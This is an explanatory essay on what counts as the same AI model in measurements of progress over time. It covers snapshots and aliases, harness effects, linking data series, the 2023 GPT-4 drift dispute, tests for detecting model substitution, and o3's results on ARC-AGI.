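# What counts as the same model or the same lab in measurements of AI progress over time

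## What has to stay the same in a trend line

Measurements of AI progress usually take the form of a trend line on a chart that plots some measure of each model's ability or size against time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, plots the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, plots the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score for each model estimated from many benchmarks. It also plots *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Readers take the slope of such a line as the pace of AI progress.

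That reading holds only if every point represents the same kind of thing, the *unit of comparison*, which might be a file of model weights, a named product or a whole company. If the early points on a chart are language models alone and the later ones are models with a web browser and a calculator, the rise in the line includes whatever those tools add. The *yardstick*, the test or index that sets each point's height, also has to stay the same, because an easier test raises the later points just as a better model would.

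A trend line also needs a consistent rule for whether to date a model by its release or by the day it was tested. If a group runs a 2024 model in 2026 with 2026 software around it and plots the score at 2024, the early end of the line goes up and the slope flattens, although no model has changed.

Whoever draws a trend line also has to decide which models to include. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute when released. A stricter *frontier series* includes only models that were the best or largest yet when released. It cannot fall, because any release short of the record is left out. For its broader list of notable models, Epoch AI requires only one of several criteria, such as more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users or a high training cost, and its staff can add others at their discretion. When a model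 family has many versions, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most compute, though fine-tuned models complicate that count. This preference suits a chart of the largest training runs but would mislead on a chart of the models most people use.

### From training run to product name

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, and a fixed procedure for computing text from them. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds. It begins with *pretraining*, a long run on a huge and varied body of text. A *base model* is a trained model that a developer trains further to make another model. It is usually the product of pretraining. *Post-training* is all training after pretraining. It includes *fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further, usually on less data than pretraining, and *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the weights according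 to how well the model's outputs score.

The boundary between these stages is partly a convention. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes midtraining as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, and notes that developers use the term without a standard definition. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, treats midtraining as part of making the base model.

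One base model can have many descendants, each with its own weights. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three descendants of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that the developers made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base.

Most customers use a model by sending a request with the model's name to the provider, which runs the model on its own computers. A *snapshot* is one frozen set of weights, usually sold under a dated name. An *alias* is an undated name that the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time. An undated name can be either. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot and will always refer to the same weights. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new snapshots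 behind the alias `chat-latest` on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that only two publish a central list of which snapshots their aliases currently point to.

The *harness*, which METR calls a scaffold, is the software around the weights that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The *reasoning effort* setting controls how much the model computes before it answers. The provider also runs safety filters and request routers that the customer does not see. Anthropic warns that changes to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, even though the model's name and weights stay the same.

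A model's behavior can change significantly while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and advised customers with image inputs to rerun their evaluations. Image test scores from those three days therefore don't reflect how the models behaved after the fix.

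### Four rules for calling two models the same

Under the *same weights* rule, two measurements are of the same model only if all the weights match. One more training step makes a new model. So does quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory and time. Abraham and Bucknall class quantisation as a change to the model itself. A model never improves under this rule, so any trend line has to run through different models. The rule is most useful for testing one model twice to find out whether the test has changed.

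The *same name* rule is the only one that a customer or newspaper reader can apply without help, but it can group different models together or count one model twice. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered `deepseek-chat` continuously since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall found that the model behind the name advanced through multiple versions in that time. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts three dated versions of GPT-4o, and the name without a date might have referred to any of them. Conversely, `gpt-5.6` and `gpt-5.6-sol` are two names for one model, because OpenAI routes requests for `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-5.6-sol`.

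*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how much this matters over a year. In September 2025 Facchini had four models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and tried to repeat the test twelve months later. By then the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the access route the audit used. The fourth still ran under its old identifier and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk to about four fifths of its former size. Facchini distinguishes *version drift*, in which the provider delivers the same model differently, from *product drift*, in which a name passes to another model or disappears. The surviving model counts as a case of version drift, though outsiders have only the provider's word that its weights stayed the same.

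*Same descent* treats all models trained further from one base model as the same model, so the three Olmo models count as one. The rule helps identify the source of a gain, because if two models share a base, a larger pretraining run cannot explain why the later one scores higher. But applying it requires a published record of which model was trained from which. Olmo's developers release checkpoints from each stage of training, while outsiders studying a closed model depend on what the company discloses.

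The remaining rule, *same product or system*, covers the weights, harness, tools and reasoning effort together. "System" is the stricter term and means one exact configuration, while "product" means a service that continues as its parts change, as ChatGPT does each time OpenAI puts a new model behind it. Some names now refer to combinations of a model and a harness. In November 2026 OpenAI released `gpt-6.2-sol-healthcare` and three similar configurations, each of which pairs an existing model with a harness for clinical questions. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 programming tasks and concluded that a model's name alone is not enough to compare coding agents.

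The table applies the rules to five ordinary changes. One of them is merging, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines as combining the weights of several networks into a single model without additional training, for example by averaging them.

| Change | Same weights? | Same name? | Same descent? | Same product or system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | No | If the provider keeps the name | No, there is a new base model | Product possibly, system no |
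| Fine-tuning | No | If the provider keeps the name | Yes | Product possibly, system no |
| Larger version of the same design | No | Perhaps the family name, rarely the full name | No, it has its own base model | Product possibly, system no |
| Merged weights | No | If the provider keeps the name | Yes if all parents share a base, otherwise mixed | Product possibly, system no |
| New harness | Yes | Usually | Yes | Product possibly, system no |

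The name in every row of the table depends on a commercial decision, so a new or unchanged name is weak evidence about what happened to the weights. Merging complicates grouping by descent, because a model with parents from two different bases belongs to both lines, and a chart with one line per base has no obvious place for it.

### How the question decides the rule

Which of the four rules is correct depends on the question. A company deciding which coding agent to buy should compare systems, because that is what it will run. Someone who asks whether larger pretraining runs still pay off should compare base models, or models with matching post-training, under one harness; otherwise gains from better software will be attributed to the training run. The product is the natural unit for asking what the public can use this year. A regulator who relies on last year's test needs both the exact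 snapshot and the way the provider serves it to be unchanged. A successor from the same family is not a close enough substitute, because when Facchini tested the successors of the retired models, they showed the same bias in the same direction, but the size of the bias differed.

Choosing the wrong unit can produce an error as large as the progress a chart is supposed to show. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects scores from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software-engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, while the top six models in the standard harness were within 4.9 points of one another. Zhang and colleagues take such figures as evidence that, among comparable models on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. The comparison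 somewhat understates the differences between models, since six models chosen for their high scores are bound to be close together. Still, a chart that switched harnesses between two releases could show a 9.5-point gain even if the model's weights had not changed.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far the answer depends on the unit. They fitted a statistical model to results from 22 benchmarks for agents, that is, for models that act through tools over many steps. Their measure of reliability is

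$$\text{reliability} = \frac{S}{S + E}$$

where $S$ is the variance that comes from lasting differences between the things in the ranking, and $E$ is the variance from features of the test that could reorder them. A value of 1 would mean that the ranking contains no such noise. Some models happen to work especially well in one particular harness. If the ranking is of systems, this good fit is a real advantage and belongs in $S$. If the ranking is of models, it is an accident of the set-up and belongs in $E$. With the same kind of data, reliability came out at 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, and at 0.148 to 0.841 for models.

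Adding test questions does little about this. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

$$\frac{V_M}{V_M + V_{MH}/n}$$

where $V_M$ is the variance between models, $V_{MH}$ the variance from the fit between model and harness, and $n$ the number of harnesses. If both variances were 1 and the testers used two harnesses, reliability could never exceed 0.67, whatever the number of tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 with the harnesses now in the data. Their estimates of $V_{MH}$ rest on thin evidence, as each of the nine benchmarks in their main dataset covers only two or three harnesses. Their "model" is also not quite a set of weights. They count GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models, which the rule of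 same weights would treat as one.

### Joining two series through an overlap

The definition behind a trend line eventually has to change, because the best models reach the top of a test or because nobody runs bare models any more. Price statisticians have faced the same problem for much longer. Their standard answer is the *matched-models method*, which the International Monetary Fund describes in *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a draft chapter for its manual on consumer price indexes. A price collector records an item's characteristics in enough detail to find the same item again the next month, and compares its price only with its own earlier price. The higher price of a better washing machine therefore does not count as inflation.

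When an item disappears, the statistical office needs a replacement, which may differ in quality. If both items were on sale together for a while, the office can use that *overlap* to estimate the difference in quality from the difference in their prices. It then removes that difference from the later comparison, to leave only the change in price. People who measure AI progress use the same method to remove the effect of a change in how quality is measured and keep the change in quality itself. Their overlap is a set of models measured under both the old definition and the new one.

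Suppose a group charts the score of the best model each year. At first it counts only models without tools, and the best one scores 20 in 2024 and 30 in 2025. It then switches to models with tools, and the best one scores 36 in 2025 and 54 in 2026. A reader who compares only the first and last scores on the chart, 20 and 54, finds growth by a factor of 2.7.

But the group measured the 2025 model under both definitions, and the change of definition alone raised its result from 30 to 36. Multiplying the old series by 36/30, or 1.2, converts the 2024 figure from 20 to 24, so growth to the new series' 54 is a factor of 2.25. Multiplying the growth within each series, 30/20 and 54/36, also gives 2.25. Over the two years, the raw figures imply growth of about 64% a year, and the linked figures imply 50%.

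Only the same-weights rule works for the overlap. Suppose the group tests an alias in spring under the old definition and in autumn under the new one, and the provider moves the alias to a better snapshot in between. The factor of 1.2 then includes some real progress, and the linking removes that progress from the trend.

The calculation also assumes that the ratio between the two definitions is the same at every level of capability. Nobody in the example ran the 2024 model with tools. If it was too weak to use them, it would have scored 20 under the new definition as well, and growth under that definition would be 2.7 after all. If the tools would have made up for exactly what it lacked, it could have scored 30, and growth would be only 1.8. The four numbers on the chart are consistent with both of these results and with the calculated one.

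Real results give good reason to doubt that the ratio is constant. Zhang and colleagues report scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, for the same models in two harnesses on a small version of the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and that of GPT-5 at medium effort from 46% to 12%, so the ratio between the harnesses is 2 for one model and almost 4 for the other. Linking by differences instead of ratios has a similar problem, because these two models each lost 34 points but o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, lost nearly 48. The test has only 50 tasks, so 12% means six solved, and some of the disagreement is surely chance. Even so, a link based on a single overlapping model would have been misleading here.

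Multiplying percentages by a fixed ratio can also produce impossible scores near the top of the scale, since a factor of 1.2 would turn an old score of 90% into 108%. A better overlap includes several models, both weak and strong, so that the group can check whether the ratio changes with the score. METR's time-horizon chart, which joins results from two suites of tasks, relies on models of this kind.

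Such an overlap has to be in place before the old models become unavailable. The IMF chapter warns price collectors against waiting until an item is no longer available, because they then compare an old item at the end of its life with a new one at the start, and it suggests that switching earlier may work better. Waiting is worse with AI models, since nobody outside the company can run a retired one. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. Models with downloadable weights are safer because, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* notes, a user with enough computing power can run a known version.

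Even careful linking becomes unreliable when products turn over quickly, as laptops do in the IMF's example. If the statistical office never replaces laptops that leave the market, its sample shrinks and stops being representative, but continual linking to new ones has biased price indexes. Errors in the links multiply, so five successive links that are each 5% too high overstate the total growth by about 28%. For such markets, the IMF chapter suggests hedonic regression, which estimates how price depends on characteristics such as speed and memory, and so does not need the same laptop in two periods. Triplett's *Handbook on Hedonic Indexes and Quality Adjustments in Price Indexes* (2004), written for the OECD with information technology in mind, explains this approach alongside the conventional ones. Hedonic regression requires characteristics that mean the same thing for old and new machines.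 A gigabyte of memory does, but that is harder to claim for a benchmark score when some models ran with tools and others without.

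## GPT-4 in 2023: one name for two different models

An old model and its replacement overlap only while the provider offers both. For GPT-4, its strongest language model in 2023, OpenAI promised an overlap of at least a year. It had released the model in March under the alias `gpt-4`, which pointed to the snapshot `gpt-4-0314`. In June, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced a second snapshot, `gpt-4-0613`, fine-tuned to issue commands to other software. The alias would switch to the new snapshot on 27 June, and customers who wanted to keep the March model had to request it by its dated name. The announcement called the undated names "stable model names", although the models behind them were about to change. OpenAI made the same switch for GPT-3.5, its cheaper model.

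Complaints came quickly. On 14 June, one developer wrote that the new GPT-3.5 was significantly worse in French and other languages, in a forum post that appears in Virtualization Review's *New OpenAI Functions Flop Amid 'More Stupid' Dev Complaints* (2023). A month later, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers sent each snapshot the same questions, added no system prompt of their own (standing instructions that precede the user's text), and set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to a low 0.1. Because they tested snapshots and not the alias, they knew whether the March or June model had produced each answer.

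The first version of their paper covered four tasks: recognising prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. GPT-4 classified 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts how this result made the news, with headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou told the magazine that this was an oversimplification, and that it is very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

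### Five hundred questions with the same answer

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that the right answer to all 500 questions was yes. A test of this kind measures which answer a model favours. If $s$ is the share of primes in the test, $a$ the accuracy on primes and $b$ the accuracy on composite numbers (those with other divisors), then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

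A model that always answers "prime" has $a=1$ and $b=0$. It scores 100% when every number is prime and 50% when half are. A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% and 50% on the same two tests. Neither model can tell a prime from a composite, but a switch from the first to the second looks like a total collapse on the all-prime test and like no change on the balanced one.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested whether this had happened by giving the models 500 composite numbers. The March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task. In the transcripts, the March GPT-4 listed the divisors it needed to check and then gave a result without dividing by any of them.

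Chen and colleagues then revised the paper. They added 500 composites, drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and GPT-4's accuracy on the combined set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The results on the primes had not changed. The June model correctly labelled primes that made up 1.2% of the whole set, which is 2.4% of the primes, just as before. It called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. (Chen and colleagues print 99.7%, but the two figures that they add, 49.9% and 48.8%, give 98.7%.)

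The June model thus fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account almost perfectly, but the March model does not. If the March model still classified 97.6% of the primes correctly, its overall accuracy of 84.0% means that it also classified about 70% of the composites correctly, whereas a model that always guesses "prime" would get every composite wrong.

The difference between the two sets of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and removed every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 pass that filter. Of all the composites in that range, about two thirds end in 5 or an even digit. Someone who called those numbers composite and everything else prime would get 67% of the composites and all of the primes right, or 84% overall, the same as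 the March GPT-4. The published examples fit this pattern, since the model correctly recognised 16450 and 9175 as composite but called 4323 prime, although it is divisible by 3. These examples don't prove that the model relied on the last digit, and Chen and colleagues judged its reasoning mostly sound in the eight cases they inspected. But because a model could score 84% on this test without being able to test for primes, the fall to 51% is only weak evidence that GPT-4 lost that ability.

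### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor's wider objection was that the study had measured behaviour and readers took it for capability. A *capability* is something a model can do under some prompt, and *behaviour* is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argued that models acquire capabilities in pretraining, which is so expensive that developers never repeat it for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. Two snapshots released three months apart should therefore have much the same capabilities, even if they behave very differently.

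The results for code support Narayanan and Kapoor. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site that runs submitted programs against tests. The share of answers that passed fell from 52% for the March model to 10% for the June model. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that an answer containing anything besides code was counted as a failure, even if the code was correct. The June model had put formatting marks around its programs, which chat windows use to display code, and LeetCode could not run the result. When Chen and colleagues removed the surrounding text in the revised paper, the March model still passed 52%, but the June model passed 70%, a gain of nine problems. The June model therefore wrote more programs that worked, though it did fail to follow the prompt's instruction to return only code, and this would have broken a product that used its answers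 unedited.

The revised paper covers eight tasks, and the table gives GPT-4's results on seven of them.

| Task | Counts as a success | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, 1,000 numbers | Right answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers, 500 intervals | Right count | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Programming, 50 problems | Answer passes as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same 50 problems | Answer passes once extra text is gone | 52.0% | 70.0% |
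| Questions that need a Wikipedia search | Exact match with the right answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | Right answer | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion survey, 1,506 questions | Model gives an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions, 100 | Model answers directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |

On the remaining task, visual puzzles, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gained about two points.

Some of the gains are as doubtful as the losses. For the Wikipedia questions, GPT-4 ran inside LangChain, a software framework that requires replies in a fixed format. The March model often ignored the format. Chen and colleagues print one example in which it found the right answer but LangChain could not read it. Changes in formatting made the June model look much more capable on this task and much less capable on the programming task.

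The result for happy numbers is harder to explain away. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. The prompt asked the models to count the happy numbers in an interval and, as with the primes, to reason step by step. In March GPT-4 did so, with answers averaging about 2,160 characters, and got 83.6% right. In June it wrote about 10 characters and got 35.2% right, mostly by replying that the interval contained a single happy number. When Chen and colleagues did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, the March model scored 27.0% and the June model 32.0%.

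So the June model was no worse at answering immediately. It lost nearly 50 points because it no longer wrote out its reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor could call this a change in behaviour too, but they would have to show that some other prompt, such as one with a worked example, brings the reasoning back. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues report such a test, so the claim that the June GPT-4 kept its capability is an inference from how developers train models. That inference was reasonable in 2023, but it is weaker now that developers such as those of Olmo 3 train a base model further specifically to reason.

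Chen and colleagues' own explanation was that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and they added tests of this in the third version of the paper. The largest drop they found is again partly a result of scoring. When told to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 succeeded 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June model used the brackets but was marked wrong because it capitalized the first letter of the word. Their test of combined instructions is more convincing. GPT-4's results changed by four points or less on three simple formatting instructions given one at a time, but it did 24 points worse in June than in March when asked both to remove quotation marks and to add a comma to every word.

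The distinction between capability and behaviour therefore defeats the claim that GPT-4 had become worse in general, but Chen and colleagues had not made that claim, and the distinction doesn't show that nothing was lost. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that changes in capability and changes in behaviour can look much the same to users, whose prompts stop working either way. OpenAI acknowledged in its update of 20 July that performance may get worse on some tasks even when most metrics improve.

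Every benchmark score measures behaviour, so differences in behaviour between the two snapshots complicate a trend line. A chart with a single point for GPT-4 has to use the score from one snapshot, and the choice can raise or lower that score by tens of points. A conversion factor like those used to link two data series would not help, because which snapshot scores higher depends on the task and, for code, on how the tester treats a few formatting marks.

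### Names that passed to other models

OpenAI kept reusing names, including for the dated versions of GPT-4o. When it released GPT-4 Turbo, it also released a new GPT-3.5 Turbo, `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106`, and reported a 38% improvement over the previous one on tasks that require a fixed output format. Anthropic gave the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet to one model in June 2024 and to a different one in October 2024, so if a results table lists only "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", readers have to guess which model was tested from the date of the test. A public preview can cause the same confusion, as happened with OpenAI's o3. Groups that maintain an index need a rule for versions that share a name, as Epoch AI has for the ECI.

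Dated names solve this problem if the tester records them. OpenAI promised in its update not to change a pinned snapshot in ways that affect its outputs. This promise covers the service as well as the weights, and a provider can break it unintentionally.

### Same weights, different answers

In August and early September 2025, three faults degraded the answers of several Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all three to the infrastructure that runs the models. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of the service with a much longer input limit. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic later raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

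The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next words. Under certain conditions, it returned wrong results and could leave out the most probable word. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

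A benchmark would have had trouble detecting the first fault in its early weeks. Suppose a model normally scores 70% on a test of 500 questions and every misrouted request fails, which is surely too pessimistic. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score drops by about half a point, while chance alone moves a score on such a test by about two points either way. If 16% are misrouted, the drop could reach 11 points, which is larger than the gap between many successive models. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

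The faults also affected users unevenly. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have their next request sent there too, so one tester's whole run might have been degraded while another's was unaffected. The second and third faults did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. As a result, for about a week, two people could test the same snapshot on the same day and measure different systems.

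### How an outsider can check

A model can answer the same question differently each time it is run, so Chen and colleagues measured this randomness for the opinion survey. Two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5 differed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%. The March and June versions differed from each other on 27%, far more than chance would produce.

A statistical test of identity generalises this comparison. The tester assumes that the service is still the same model (the *null hypothesis*) and calculates how often an unchanged model would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The test's *false-alarm rate* is how often it flags an unchanged service, and its *power* is how often it detects a real change. Both matter, because a test that never flags anything has no false alarms but also detects no changes.

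Miao (2026) applies a simple version of this idea in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* He asks a trusted service and a suspect one the same easy multiple-choice questions many times and compares how often each service gives each answer. Suppose the trusted service picks "blue" in 70 of 100 trials and the suspect one in 50. Two identical models would differ by at least that much in only about 4 of 1,000 such comparisons. Miao combines the results for all the questions into a single probability. He also found that the test can reject a service running the same model if its settings have changed.

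Most of this research is about fraud. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as a provider's covert use of a different model from the one it advertises and bills for, and warns that this invalidates benchmarks run through other companies' services. But anyone testing for fraud also has to decide what counts as the same model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) counts any observable deviation as a change, including one caused by rounded weights or an added prompt, which is close to the rule of same system. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead allows for honest differences in temperature, default prompt or repetition penalty, and looks for text that none of these would explain.

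API-TAIL requires a copy of the claimed model's weights. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, the tester calculates the *surprisal* $s_t$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to that token. The tester then subtracts the surprisal $H_t$ to be expected at that point, adds up the differences, and divides by their standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

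An answer from the claimed model should have a $z$ near zero, while an answer from another model will often have a high $z$. An honest provider's settings shift all the answers together, so the tester first picks the temperature at which the scores balance around zero. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

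On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. At that rate, a weekly check would produce three or four false alarms a year. In the harder part of the experiment, another model answered 10% of requests. With 200 requests, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Two older methods, including the rank-based test, detected nothing in the main comparisons when they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings. API-TAIL's developers adapted both methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

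The test did worst in the case most like GPT-4's, where a provider serves a different release from the same family. Its developers mixed answers from Qwen3.6-27B into a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B, under ordinary user settings. The test caught 69% of cases when the older model's answers came from one provider, but none when they came from the model developer's own platform, even with twice as many requests (400). Whether an outsider can tell two releases apart may therefore depend on who runs the older one.

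Rounding the weights is also hard to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that it leaves a trace only with some questions and some models. The study estimates the number of requests a tester needs as

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of requests that go to the altered model, $q$ the chance that one such answer gives it away, and $\delta$ the risk of missing it that the tester accepts. If 10% of requests go to the altered model and half of its answers give it away, a tester who accepts a 5% risk needs about 60 requests. If only one answer in ten does, the number rises to 300, and the signal is then not far above the roughly 5% of honest answers that look suspicious by chance.

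Providers could make it easier to detect model changes. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses verifiable computation, a set of techniques for proving which calculation a computer carried out. It detects more than 40% of individual requests that went to a substitute model, but its guaranteed detection rate for rounded weights is only 1.3%. That rate is still useful because a tester can check many requests. About 230 checks would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that rounds the weights for every request. The estimated false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 per request, but this is an extrapolation from experiments that covered only thousands of requests.

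The 2023 change in GPT-4 could be detected without such a sensitive test. When an alias moves to a new model, every answer comes from that model, and on 1,000 numbers the gap between 84.0% and 51.1% is about 17 times its standard error. But nobody outside OpenAI had GPT-4's weights, and most leading models today are also closed. A tester who wants to know later whether such a model has changed has to store its answers now, with the date and settings. If the requests pass through an intermediary, it also helps to fix the provider in advance and switch off automatic rerouting, as the tests in *KBF* (2026) do. A significant difference then shows that the trend line needs a break at that point. The tester still depends on the provider to learn whether the cause was new weights, a new system prompt or a fault like those of August 2025.

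## o3 and GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI tests: a model or a whole system

The two GPT-4 snapshots had different weights. Changes to the computing budget and the software around a model have moved scores on the ARC-AGI tests by as much as that change of weights moved GPT-4's scores. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and unlike anything the test-taker has practised. In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model must work out the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the model must discover the controls and the goal by playing.

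ARC Prize scores leading models on a *semi-private* set of tasks. It does not publish these tasks, but it has to send them to the companies whose models it tests.

### The o3 that OpenAI showed and the o3 it released

In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with 6 samples per task, at about $26 a task. With 1,024 samples per task, the score rose to 87.5% and the cost to $4,560 a task. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

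The costs are rough, because OpenAI had not set a price for this model and ARC Prize had to borrow one. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted a first figure of $6,677 for running the 400 public tasks, which comes to about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize later switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher, and then to that of o3-pro, $80 per million. The 33.5 million tokens of the cheaper semi-private run would therefore have cost about $2,000, $20,000 or $2,680, depending on the price list. ARC Prize had accepted that run for its public leaderboard because it cost less than $10,000, and at the o1-pro price it would not have qualified. (The table still shows $66,772 for the cheaper run on the public tasks, which is the o1-pro price.)

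OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the same semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, o3 returned only 93 of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize marked the missing seven as wrong. Seven more correct answers would have raised the score to 60%, still well below 75.7%. At high effort, o3 answered only 37 tasks, 82% of them correctly. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard because the unanswered tasks tended to be harder.

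OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the earlier one, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. The preview handled only text, while the released model also accepts images and was trained further for chat and other products. OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, but did not train the released model on them directly. It also said that the released model offers less computation per answer than the preview did.

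The o3 preview and the released o3 share a name, but they are different models under the same-weights rule and also differ as systems. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which difference caused the 23-point drop from the preview's cheaper run to the release at medium effort. ARC Prize had not tested a version of the preview without the ARC-AGI training, and it could not give the released model the preview's budget. The released model's budget was probably much smaller. It cost $2.52 a task at medium effort on ARC-AGI-2, so it presumably cost less than that on the easier ARC-AGI-1, which is under a tenth of the preview's $26.

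On a chart of the best score so far, the line rises by about 71 points from GPT-4o's score in December 2024, when it reaches the o3 preview, a system that OpenAI never sold. The released o3 doesn't appear on this chart because it scored lower than the preview. A chart of models that customers could use would also show fast progress, but the rise would be 48 points and would come four months later.

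### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored, and why the March record changed

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a model needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for a completed level as

$$S = \min\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the game's score and the last 5/15. The final score is the average over all games, of which the semi-private set has 55.

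At launch, $h$ was the action count of the second-best human player. On that baseline, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in March 2026 with 0.37%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on each level from 1 to 1.15 times the human baseline, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the old rules, a single unusually efficient run could set the baseline, and one weak level kept an excellent player below 100% overall.

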